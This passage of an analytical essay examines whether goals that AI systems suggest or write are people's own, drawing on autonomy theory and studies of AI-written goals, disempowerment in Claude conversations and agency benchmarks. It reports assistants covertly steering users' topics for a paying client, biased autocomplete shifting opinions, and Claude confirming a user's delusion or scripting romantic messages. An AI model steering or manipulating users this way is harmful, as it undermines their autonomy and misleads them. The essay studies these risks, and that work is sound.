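1. The person was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. They did not resist that development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted it if they had attended to it.
3. Their lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits self-reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress. (People may expose themselves to such things if they make that choice with a clear head.)
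4. Their reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational, which rules out inconsistencies and mistakes in logic.

The person has to accept the process, but not necessarily its result. In Christman's example, the person's autonomy depends on their attitude to how they came to be in love, not on whom they love.

This distinguishes the supervisor from the company well. The student with the drainage project knows about the supervisor's grant and probably regards it as a normal reason for suggesting a topic. The steered student would probably object on learning about the payment, in which case the goal is not autonomous, though it would be if the student did not mind.

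It is hard to establish what someone would have resisted. Many participants in the autocomplete experiments kept their new opinions after the researchers revealed the bias. They may have accepted how they came to those opinions, or they may have resented it and still found the arguments convincing. Steering can also change the values a person would use to judge it. Christman's third condition excludes influences that cloud reflection, but people can reflect clearly from premises that someone else chose for them.

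The account also helps less with the incomplete list, because it tests the desires a person has, and leaving something off the list mainly prevents a desire from forming.

### Answerability

Heidari and Mohseni provide a fourth account, though they designed it for research communities and not as a general theory of authorship. For every question a team takes up, they want one identifiable researcher who is responsible for it, can explain why it is worth pursuing, and is free in practice to reject an AI's suggestions. Applied to individuals, this account would make a goal someone's own if they can give their reasons for it and could in practice have refused it.

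The student who took the top-ranked idea easily meets this standard, but the student with the assigned topic may not if refusing it would mean losing a place on the grant. In this respect, a supervisor can threaten authorship more than an assistant does, because a student can ignore an assistant without penalty.

Hidden steering is harder to classify. The student can defend the project and could drop it, which satisfies the formal requirements. But the student cannot reject an influence they do not know about. The reasons they give may also have little to do with why they chose the project, particularly if the assistant supplied those reasons along with the idea.

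The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a related family of theories that require a person's motives to respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do. Adding this requirement would make the answerability account more demanding. Besides reciting arguments for their projects, the students would have to be disposed to change course if, for example, the satellite images turned out to be unreliable.

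| Is the goal the student's own? | Assigned topic | Top-ranked idea | Hidden steering | Incomplete list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origination | No | No | No | No |
| Endorsement | Yes, if the student wants it to move them | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| History | Yes, if they accept how they came to want it | Yes, on the same condition | No, if they would have resisted the steering | Usually yes |
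| Answerability | Only if they could have refused | Yes | Formally yes, but they cannot reject an influence they are unaware of | Yes |

The historical account gives the most plausible answers overall. Answerability adds the power to refuse, which matters for the assigned topic. Neither helps much with the incomplete list.

### The options a person had

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) deals more directly with options. It describes the autonomous person as "part author of his own life" (quoted in Burra, 2016, *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*). The word "part" matters because Raz does not expect anyone to make a life from nothing. On his account, autonomous people shape their lives to some degree through successive decisions, and to do so they need suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

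Two of Raz's examples show inadequate ranges of options. The Man in the Pit can choose only among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman can think only about staying alive. An adequate range includes both trivial choices and ones with long-term consequences, and it is varied enough to exercise a person's main capacities.

The student with the incomplete list clearly has adequate options in this sense. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks adequacy is the wrong standard and that we should ask which options would be best for a person to have. By that standard the student has lost something. But no supervisor or library offers every good project either, so if authorship required a complete list, no one would ever be the author of their choices. It seems better to treat one missing option as bad luck, and to worry more when the same kinds of option are repeatedly missing or the person has nowhere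 else to look. Raz's focus on whole lives supports this, because taking one topic from an assistant barely affects a person's authorship of their life, though taking every next step from it might affect it considerably.

People can also adjust what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences that change in this way adaptive. The person does not intend the change, unlike someone who deliberately learns to be content with what is available.

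The fox knows about the grapes, but a student who never hears of the missing project has no preference about it to adapt. The incomplete list is therefore a different problem. Adaptive preferences are more likely when AI makes some work much easier. Suppose the geography student remembers her idea about tenants, finds that the assistant can do little to help with it, and a month later believes it was never very interesting. Elster suggests a way to tell this from a real change of mind. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the option becomes available again, while one that comes from experience tends to last. If someone gave the student a ready-made set of bedroom temperatures and her interest returned, her loss of interest would probably have been adaptive.

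This check can miss preferences that formed under bad conditions long ago and have since become settled. The woman in Christman's example still does not want to leave after she becomes able to.

### Manipulation and ordinary influence

Hidden steering looks like manipulation and a supervisor's suggestion usually does not, but philosophers have no agreed definition that explains the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with an example in which Irving has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants. He could still exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People call all of these tactics manipulation, and none of them is coercion or rational persuasion.

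One proposal, that manipulation bypasses reason as people imagine subliminal advertising does, sets the bar too high, because none of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily notice. The company's secret payment fits this definition, as does much of the influence in the autocomplete experiments, where most people thought the suggestions were balanced. Nagging and guilt trips do not fit it, since they are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that manipulation hides the influencer's intention, but not necessarily the influence.

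The order of a list can be manipulative even though every list has to put something first. The encyclopedia uses the example of a crowded subway car to rebut a similar defence of nudges. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door is still at fault. An assistant's developer likewise can't avoid influencing people's choices, but can still be at fault for choosing an order that serves a paying client.

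Intention matters a great deal to Raz. If two people face identical choices, but only one of them does so because someone deliberately interfered, only that person's autonomy has been invaded. By this standard, the incomplete list is not manipulation. Systems that choose suggested questions to attract clicks are an intermediate case, because their developers intend the clicks but usually have no preference about which topic a user ends up with.

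A forum comment on *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* proposes that a system manipulates people if it reliably steers them towards a certain kind of action whatever they would have preferred. This criterion does not depend on intentions. A researcher could test for such steering by giving the same assistant to students who care about tenants, rivers or air pollution. If nearly all of them end up with projects that use satellites, the assistant is probably not responding to what they care about. The result would not be conclusive, since satellites could be the best tool for all three subjects.

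In practice, it may be enough to ask whether people would accept the influence if they understood it. A supervisor can say "I have a grant for this" and most students will still be happy to consider the topic, but a company that pays to promote a topic has good reason to keep the payment secret. Whether the influence still works after disclosure is the wrong test, because biased autocomplete shifted people's opinions even when researchers had warned them about it.

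### If the goal is good and the person is content

Perhaps none of this matters as long as a project is good and the person is happy with it. Everybody's goals depend on luck. A scientist may owe a career to a teacher's passing remark, or to the one interesting book in a small library, and nobody thinks the career is less theirs. On a view that *Personal Autonomy* calls strictly coherentist, people govern themselves if their motives fit their own point of view, regardless of where their attitudes came from or whether they are well informed.

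Good reasons also remain good whoever supplies them. Suppose the steered student's project leads to heat warnings that save lives. If the company's payment were then discovered, it would be perverse to tell the student to abandon the project, since that would harm the people who need the warnings, make the student miserable and benefit nobody. Judging goals strictly by their origins could also favour the well connected. Students with excellent supervisors can be proud of how they came to their projects, while a student at a struggling department may get the first real choice of projects from an assistant.

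This is convincing for goals that people already have. If independent evidence shows that the project is worthwhile, and the student still wants it after learning the full story, its history is no reason to give it up. Frankfurt's example of the two switches makes this easier to accept, because the company can have done something wrong even if the goal is fully the student's.

However, the student's contentment is weak evidence that the project is good, because the same steering could have made the student equally content with a worse one. In the study where researchers carried out AI ideas, the more exciting proposals tended to lead to less exciting papers. The good outcome also doesn't justify the steering, since an assistant that will favour satellite projects for one client can favour something useless for the next. So a goal's origin can matter a great deal in deciding which influences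 to allow, even when it matters little in deciding whether to keep the goal.

### Who should choose the questions

Heidari and Mohseni consider the same issue for whole communities. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but does not explain its answers. People should use it, but someone would still have to decide what to ask. Their argument that people should do the deciding has roughly these steps:

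1. Assume that AI does the main work of science better than human researchers do, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less effort. This is an assumption about competence, and does not imply that the AI shares human values.
2. One indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding, in the service of human ends and values.
3. Facts alone do not determine which understanding is worth having. That depends on human interests.
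4. Human ends are not fixed facts that someone could simply look up. Communities form them, and give them authority, partly by deliberating.
5. If an AI chose the questions, its choice would bypass this deliberation, even if it was the choice people would have made.
6. Whoever makes these judgments should have to answer to the community for them, and current AI systems cannot.
7. Accountable humans should therefore decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

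The argument depends most on the fourth step. If people's ends were fixed, measuring them accurately might be enough. Deliberation plausibly changes what people want, for instance when they hear from those whom a decision would affect. But the step has less force where the end is already clear. Nobody needs a long debate to find out that people want a cure for a fatal disease. They need to decide which line of research is most likely to produce one, and by assumption the AI is better at judging that. Heidari and Mohseni leave such decisions to researchers. They add that methods can involve value judgments, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would do serious harm, so researchers and the people affected sometimes need to decide together. This is true, but it supports human control over those judgments more than over every choice of hypothesis.

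They turn their principle into a two-part test for handing research tasks to AI:

- Human understanding. A community should delegate a task only if it can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
- Human direction. Judgments about which questions matter and what findings mean stay with accountable humans. The public institutions and communities that research affects have authority over its goals, priorities and uses, while researchers have authority over the scientific process.

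They recommend practices for each stage of research to help projects meet the test. A project could pass one part of the test and fail the other. For example, if an AI chose a question and scientists understood the answer perfectly, the project would pass on human understanding but fail on human direction.

One objection that Heidari and Mohseni discuss is that people die when research is delayed. If AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human-led research would be hard to defend to the patients. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors could use a treatment that works in trials before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. In exceptional emergencies, a community could decide democratically to suspend the requirement of understanding during the research, provided it disclosed this and gave the results priority for later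 study. People would still choose the goals. Heidari and Mohseni admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because effort that goes into explaining one cure can't go into finding another. Their replies also deal mainly with understanding, but human direction can cause delay too, if committees are slow or reject the AI's best proposals. Their only answer to this is that people should set the standards and make any overrides openly.

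Another objection is that dependence on experts is normal. Most scientists trust results they could not check, so trusting a reliable AI might be no different. Heidari and Mohseni answer that an expert's understanding exists within the community, where others can question it and hold the expert to account. If no human understands an AI's result, the community lacks that understanding. This is a good reply when nobody can follow the AI's explanation, but when people can, the AI is more like a teacher. Heidari and Mohseni's test allows people to learn from an AI in this way.

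A third possibility is that AI could join the scientific community and might then count as one of the members who understand and choose. Heidari and Mohseni think AI's understanding would still not be human understanding, the aim they defend. They are more open to AI sharing in the choice of direction. Unlike human members, AI systems currently risk no reputation and face no sanctions, but communities have changed their membership rules before. If AI systems could one day answer for their claims, the wider community would have to decide how to share direction with them. The sixth step of the argument therefore depends on how things are now, and only the point about deliberation is meant to hold however good AI becomes.

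That point is hardest to defend when an AI knows our values perfectly. Funders and scientists already choose most questions with little input from the people affected, so such an AI might serve the public better than they do. Heidari and Mohseni grant this and welcome AI that proposes research agendas. But they compare letting AI choose the agenda to cancelling an election because a computer can predict the winner. Even if the prediction were certain, the winner would have no authority, because authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. They accept that research funding falls well short of this ideal and conclude that deliberation about priorities should be more inclusive.

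### From elections to one person's projects

The election analogy is fairly convincing for a community's priorities, because people who disagree have to live with one result and a vote gives the losing side a reason to accept it. But a person choosing a project has no losing side to satisfy. If an assistant could predict with certainty which of ten projects the geography student would choose after a month of thought, making her spend the month might seem pointless.

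The student can also let someone else choose for her, whereas voters cannot hand an election over to a forecaster. People let friends order for them in restaurants, and some students ask their supervisors for a topic because they would rather get started. If the student knowingly asks an assistant to choose and can change her mind later, the decision to delegate is hers. Nobody else has grounds to object unless the project involves public money or other people's work depends on it.

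The analogy does carry over in one respect, since deliberation can change what an individual cares about, as it can for a community. During her month of thought, the student might visit some tenants, find that she likes fieldwork, or discover that she cares more about housing than about heat. A perfect prediction of her choice would take all this into account, but she would start the project without having had those experiences. She might understand her own reasons less well and find it harder to adapt when the project ran into trouble. This matters much more for three years of work than for a weekend's reading.

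The rest of the analogy applies again when many people delegate to the same assistant. A thousand students may each have every right to let it choose their questions, and may be content with the result. Together, they would largely determine what their field studies without anyone having deliberated about the field's priorities.

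## What happens when an AI writes a person's goals

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested whether people do less about goals that an AI has written for them. They focused on psychological ownership, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. In the theory Chi and colleagues use, this feeling comes from controlling a thing, knowing it well and investing oneself in it.

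### The experiment

In early 2026, 470 American adults who had made no New Year's resolutions each wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including its rewards and frustrations. The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups. One group read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three of their own. For the other group, GPT-5.2 drafted three SMART goals from each person's reflection, and the person had to retype them word for word.

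The AI's goals met the SMART criteria much better than the goals people wrote themselves. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the AI's goals an average of 4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for people's own. Human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90 goals. But the participants felt differently.

| Average rating out of 7 | Wrote their own goals | Retyped the AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 |
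| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Expected difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 |

All these differences except the one in clarity are statistically significant. Chi and colleagues had predicted that people would be at least as confident about the AI's goals, because well-defined goals should look more achievable. Instead, people were less confident, even though they expected the AI's goals to be less difficult. One possible reason is that the question asked about achieving the goal "in the stated time frame", and people may have doubted they would meet a deadline they had not set.

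People differed a great deal in how much they felt that the goals the AI wrote were their own. Their ratings were spread almost as widely as if they had fallen evenly across the whole scale, so some people must have felt strong ownership.

Two weeks later, 332 people returned, in similar proportions from each group. Those who had written their own goals remembered them more accurately, and 72.8% of them said they had taken at least one concrete action towards two or more of their three goals, compared with 46.6% of those who had retyped the AI's. There was little sign that people had come to feel more ownership of the AI's goals, since their average ownership rating was now 4.23.

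### Does ownership explain the difference?

Chi and colleagues think that it does, and they support this with a mediation analysis. This method estimates how much of the difference between two groups runs through a third factor. For commitment, it works roughly like this:

1. People who retyped the AI's goals rated their ownership 2.03 points lower.
2. Among people in the same group, each extra point of ownership went with about 0.64 points more commitment. (This figure is worked out from the published results.)
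3. Multiplying the two gives 1.3 points.
4. The whole gap in commitment was 1.52 points, so ownership accounts for about 85% of it.

Ownership accounted for 84% to 108% of the difference in each rating from the first session. A share above 100% means that the difference left after accounting for ownership was in the opposite direction. Ownership accounted for only 32% of the difference in action two weeks later, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero.

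The SMART scores explained none of the gap in ownership, commitment, importance or confidence. This is weaker evidence against the value of well-formed goals than it seems. The AI's goals all had nearly the same score, so almost all the information about the effect of quality came from the goals people wrote themselves.

The analysis also does not prove that ownership causes action. The researchers randomised who wrote the goals, but they could not randomise how much ownership each person felt. Suppose the AI happened to give the goal of learning the piano to a participant who had always wanted to learn. Because she already wanted to play, she would probably feel that the goal was hers, and she would probably practise. She would then count as evidence that ownership leads to action. Chi and colleagues point out that they measured ownership two weeks before they asked about action. This makes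 it unlikely that the action produced the feeling, but it does not rule out a common cause.

A simpler weakness of the very high shares for the other ratings is that the questions overlap. Someone who agrees that "these are *my* goals" is unlikely to deny that they reflect what she truly wants.

The piano example also raises a doubt about the main comparison. The model was given only a description of each person's past year, and the instructions had not asked people to connect it with any plans. People who wrote their own goals could draw on everything they knew about themselves. The AI's goals may therefore have felt foreign partly because they were the wrong goals for that person. A cleaner experiment would first ask everyone what they wanted to achieve, then have an AI write up those wishes for a randomly chosen half. If ownership and action were still lower in that half, the difference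 would be due to the AI doing the writing.

### People with little confidence in themselves

Before the task, participants completed a questionnaire on self-efficacy, their general confidence that they can do what they set out to do. The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low self-efficacy (one standard deviation below average) than among people with high self-efficacy (one standard deviation above), at roughly 2.5 points compared with 1.6. Chi and colleagues suggest that general confidence helps people feel that an AI-written goal is still theirs.

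They find this troubling because they expect unconfident people to be the most likely to ask an AI for help. The experiment did not test that expectation, because participants didn't choose whether to use AI. Self-efficacy also explained very little of the variation between individuals, so it would poorly predict how a particular person will react. Still, the finding suggests that writing a goal for a user who seems unsure of herself may be the wrong kind of help.

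### Delegation and suggestion

The participants had to keep and rate all three of the AI's goals and could not edit them. The experiment therefore tested full delegation rather than suggestion. If an assistant suggested three goals to the geography student, she could keep the one she liked and ignore the others.

Chi and colleagues argue that retyping probably reduced the loss of ownership, because effort tends to increase attachment. But retyping could also have increased the loss, because copying out sentences while a program checks every word may feel like a punishment.

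The figures for action also have limits. People reported their own behaviour, and a single small step counted as much as daily effort. It is easier to take one step towards a vague goal than towards a precise one, and some people may have written down things they were already doing. Everyone in the experiment had goals, so it cannot show whether the AI's goals led to more action than having none. Two weeks is also too short to show who would achieve their goals. These problems could explain some of the 26-point gap, but probably not all of it.

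An earlier experiment suggests that choosing which goal to pursue matters even when people supply the goals themselves. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, had people enter at least five goals of their own, with estimates of each goal's value and the time required. A planning algorithm (not a language model) then recommended which goal to put first. People's median motivation to pursue that goal was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8 among people who chose their own most important goal. They planned to spend 2 hours on it in the following week, compared with 8 hours for those who chose their own.

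Part of this gap was almost inevitable, because most people care less about their other goals than about their favourite. The algorithm also tended to pick small tasks that people could finish quickly. Randomly picked goals motivated people about as much as the algorithm's choices did, and people rated the random ones more useful and interesting.

### Would editing help?

Research on writing gives some idea of what might happen if people could edit an AI's draft. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people produce postcards from New York in four ways: writing the text themselves, changing up to 30 words of an AI's draft, choosing one of three AI drafts, or accepting a single AI draft. People felt more in control when they could edit. But they felt less ownership with all three kinds of AI help than when they wrote alone, and ownership did not differ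 significantly among the three. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from editing. Most people still signed the AI's postcards with their own names, so signing a text doesn't reliably show that someone feels it is theirs.

Contributing more does seem to help. In Joshi and Vogel (2024), *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, 31 people produced stories of 150 to 200 words, either alone or by writing a prompt for GPT-3.5. Average ownership, out of 7, rose with the length of the prompt:

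- 1.80 with a prompt of at least three words
- 3.90 with 50 to 100 words
- 4.57 with 150 to 200 words
- 6.29 when they wrote the story themselves.

In a second experiment, people's sense of ownership levelled off at about 4.7, even when the prompt was longer than the story. At that point people were writing as much as they would have alone, but the model still wrote the final text. The amount of AI text may also matter. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites an earlier finding that paragraphs suggested by AI reduce ownership more than suggested sentences do.

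Unlike a story, a goal such as learning the piano can matter deeply to a person who doesn't care at all how it is worded. These results may therefore overstate the downside of letting an AI improve the wording of a goal that someone already has.

### When the AI asks and the person writes

An assistant can also help by asking questions and leaving the person to answer them. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) had 543 people in Britain each use one of five chatbots to set a personal goal, such as running a marathon, and plan an action towards it. The plainest chatbot worked like a form, and another led people through the task in fixed steps. The other three followed the same steps but used GPT-4o to add examples tailored to the person, feedback on whatever was missing, or both.

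Goals written with the form scored 2.15 out of 4 for specificity. Those written with the fixed steps scored 2.74, and those written when the chatbot also gave feedback, such as asking for a date, scored 3.41. Adding only the tailored examples did not improve on the fixed steps. People may therefore be able to get much of the gain in quality that Chi and colleagues found without an AI supplying any goals.

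Motivation did not rise with quality here either. People who used the chatbot with every feature were no more committed than those who used the form, and their intention to act was lower (5.22 out of 7, compared with 5.87). They may have felt pushed, or they may have realised while working out the details how much effort the goal would take, in which case a weaker intention could be more sensible. The experiment did not track whether people went on to achieve their goals.

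A later trial did follow people up. In Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, employed adults set three goals for the coming month after talking to an AI career coach called Leon, after answering written questions on similar topics, or with no help. Two weeks later, the Leon group rated their progress at 3.45 out of 7, compared with 3.34 for the written-questions group and 3.02 for the group with no help. Leon's advantage over no help was statistically significant, but its advantage over the written questions was not.

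The analysis covers 323 of the 517 people who started. The written questions took at least 20 minutes, and 53 people gave up on them during the first session. Those who stayed may have been unusually determined, which would make the questions look more effective than they were.

Leon's clearest effect was to make people feel more accountable for their progress. A mediation analysis suggested that this feeling helped them, but the researchers did not randomise the feeling, a weakness shared with the analysis of ownership. Leon also seems to have had an agenda effect, probably a welcome one, by changing which goals people set. About 40% of the goals in its group had nothing to do with careers, compared with 11% to 13% in the other groups. Its instructions were to help with careers but give priority to whatever the user thought most important.

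Leon's results are compatible with those of Chi and colleagues, since Leon's users helped form their own goals and could resist its direction. But the trials used different participants and outcomes, and neither chatbot study measured psychological ownership. A direct comparison would randomly assign people to write their goals alone, answer an AI's questions, edit an AI's draft or retype it.

### Ownership, autonomous motivation and self-concordance

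Psychologists distinguish psychological ownership from two related ideas. Autonomous motivation means acting because one wants to, without feeling pressured. Self-concordance is the degree to which a goal fits a person's lasting interests and values. In the trial of Leon, people rated four reasons for pursuing each goal from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated:

self-concordance = (enjoyment + personal value) − (guilt + outside pressure)

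If the geography student rated her shade project 4 for enjoyment, 4 for value, 2 for guilt and 3 for pressure, it would score 3 on a scale from −8 to 8. Because the formula uses her reasons for acting, it also measures something close to autonomous motivation. Average scores were about the same in all three groups, perhaps because everyone had chosen their own goals. Leon's users made more progress than people without help, but their goals did not fit their values any better by this measure.

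A goal can have one of these qualities without the others. Suppose a student has long cared about tenants but has never managed to turn that concern into a project, and an assistant drafts one that fits her values exactly. The goal is highly self-concordant, but she may feel at first that the draft belongs to the assistant.

Suppose a satellite company secretly pays for another assistant. It asks a student which images look most interesting, responds warmly to any answer that involves the images, and asks for a deadline. The student writes every word of the goal, works hard on it and comes to love the subject. The ownership score would be close to 7, and self-concordance and autonomous motivation could also be high. On an endorsement account of authorship, the goal would be the student's own, but on a historical account it might not be.

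Chi and colleagues recommend that assistants help people put their own goals into words instead of writing goals for them. This would probably protect people's ownership of their goals, but it could also make it harder for them to notice when the assistant is steering them. Co-writers in the autocomplete study similarly felt in control while the assistant influenced their topics.

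## How authorship of goals could be measured

A questionnaire can record how strongly people feel that a goal is theirs, but people steered by an assistant without noticing may give the same answers as people who chose alone. Most people who wrote with biased autocomplete thought its suggestions were balanced, and Yang's investors rated the assistant that had switched their letter much like the one that had followed their instructions. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a study of 22 people, one of whom felt in control after telling the chatbot not to say random things. The chatbot may well have followed that instruction, but that doesn't show who chose the topics.

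Self-reports can also be wrong in the other direction. Someone who has always wanted to learn the piano may say the goal feels foreign just because an AI worded it. Researchers still have to ask people, since nobody else can observe what a person wants, but they also need evidence that does not depend on the person noticing the influence.

### A measure for each account of authorship

| Account | What a researcher could observe | What could mislead |
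|---|---|---|
| Origination | Who first raised the idea in the conversation log | The person may have had the idea before opening the assistant |
| Endorsement | Whether the person still wants the goal after reflection and a delay | People may keep a goal because they have already put work into it |
| History | Whether the person accepts how the goal arose after seeing a replay | The log may leave out what matters most, such as a secret payment |
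| Answerability | Whether the person can defend the goal without the assistant, and could have dropped it | A fluent speaker can defend a goal they don't care about |

For the geography student, the log would show that the assistant mentioned shade first, but it would omit her idea about tenants because she never typed it. To capture that idea, researchers would need a list she wrote before opening the assistant. They would also need a rule for deciding when two ideas are the same. If she types "heat" and the assistant replies "shade", the assistant may have proposed a new problem or only made hers more precise. Two people could code the log separately, without knowing which speaker was the assistant, and report how often they agreed.

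Testing whether people endorse a goal takes time. Chi and colleagues asked people about ownership again after two weeks, but they didn't ask again how important the goals were, because they treated importance as stable. Importance would be one of the most useful things to ask about twice when testing endorsement.

However, a change of mind can be hard to interpret. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues in which people worked through four career activities, from choosing a goal to imagining their future selves, either with a GPT-4o agent or in an online journal. Those with the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. The agent may have undermined good plans or helped people realise that their plans had never suited them. Commitment would fall in both cases, so researchers would have to ask people why they had changed their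 minds and see what they did next.

To test the historical account, researchers could replay the conversation to the person, as Bhat and colleagues did with their writers, and add anything the person could not have seen, such as the developer's hidden instructions. They should then ask separately whether the person accepts how they came to the goal and whether they still want it. The answers might differ, since someone could resent a satellite company's secret payment but still love the satellites.

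Answerability has to be tested without the assistant. *Althea* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fact-checking, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that a person must be the source of their own judgments, not just receive correct ones. It also describes a test from research on apprenticeship, in which a teacher gradually withdraws support to see what the learner can do alone. For a research goal, an interviewer could raise objections that the assistant never discussed. The power to refuse needs a separate test, such as offering the person equal support for a different project.

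### Disempowerment potential in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. They use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences.

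Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above what they care about, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user to distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgments or actions against their own values. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses it.

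The analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential. It also rated four factors that might increase the risk: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability.
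3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as expressions of regret.
4. Software grouped summaries of similar conversations, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

The moderate rates below come from the summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

| Potential for | Severe | Moderate | What a severe case looks like |
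|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Inauthentic value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Actions against one's values | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Mild cases of each kind were more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development and for education and careers.

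In some romantic conversations, Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users had usually asked for this help, with questions such as "what should I say". Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up control and that Claude went along with it.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgments that were not their own. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more favourable ratings than average. People choose whether to rate a conversation, so the sample is not typical, but the results support the worry that approval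 is least informative when someone has not noticed the assistant's influence.

User approval matters because developers train assistants partly with preference models, which predict which reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to pick the best from sets of different sizes. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little as the sets grew. Training with such a model might therefore have little effect on how often assistants give disempowering replies.

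### What "potential" leaves unproved

A high rating for potential does not show that anyone's beliefs or actions changed. Someone who asks Claude to write a break-up message may know exactly what they want to say but struggle to put it into words. The study also has no counterfactual baseline, so it cannot show whether the same people would have done better with a friend's advice or no advice at all.

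The researchers found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of actual harm to value judgments in the main sample. They think these figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell Claude. That is plausible, but classifier errors could also make the figures too high.

More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. Even a low error rate matters when severe cases are so rare. If Opus wrongly labelled 1 ordinary conversation in 10,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for more than half of a rate of 1 in 6,000.

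Anthropic was also studying its own product. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked there, and its models scored the conversations, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic has an interest in low numbers, though it published unwelcome results, including a rise in disempowerment potential between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users rated. A change in which users give ratings could explain some of that rise. The researchers released their prompts, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their assistants.

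The scales' main limitation for studying the choice of research problems is that they don't measure changes in which problems a person pursues. The geography student's beliefs about trees were at least partly true, she didn't ask for moral verdicts, and she chose the project herself. Opus would probably have rated her conversation "none" or "mild", even though her plans no longer included the tenants. The low rate for education and careers is therefore weak evidence about agenda effects.

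### Benchmarks of support for agency

Benchmarks give every model the same tests, which makes assistants easier to compare than real conversations do. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they thought would support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willingly by acting in their environment.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
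|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user has stated | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's text | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |
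| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 possible user messages, and the researchers kept 500 good and varied ones. Another model, OpenAI's o3, started each reply at 10 points and deducted points for listed faults. When users asked for a major decision, assistants typically hesitated but still ended with a recommendation.

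A model could do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but scored only 25.1% on avoiding value manipulation. That test set odd values, such as a strong liking for palindromes, against ordinary benefits such as money. A model lost points if it urged the user to take the money. Of the six tests, this one comes closest to measuring whether an assistant replaces a person's goals with more conventional ones, but a fondness for palindromes is a poor stand-in for an unusual research interest.

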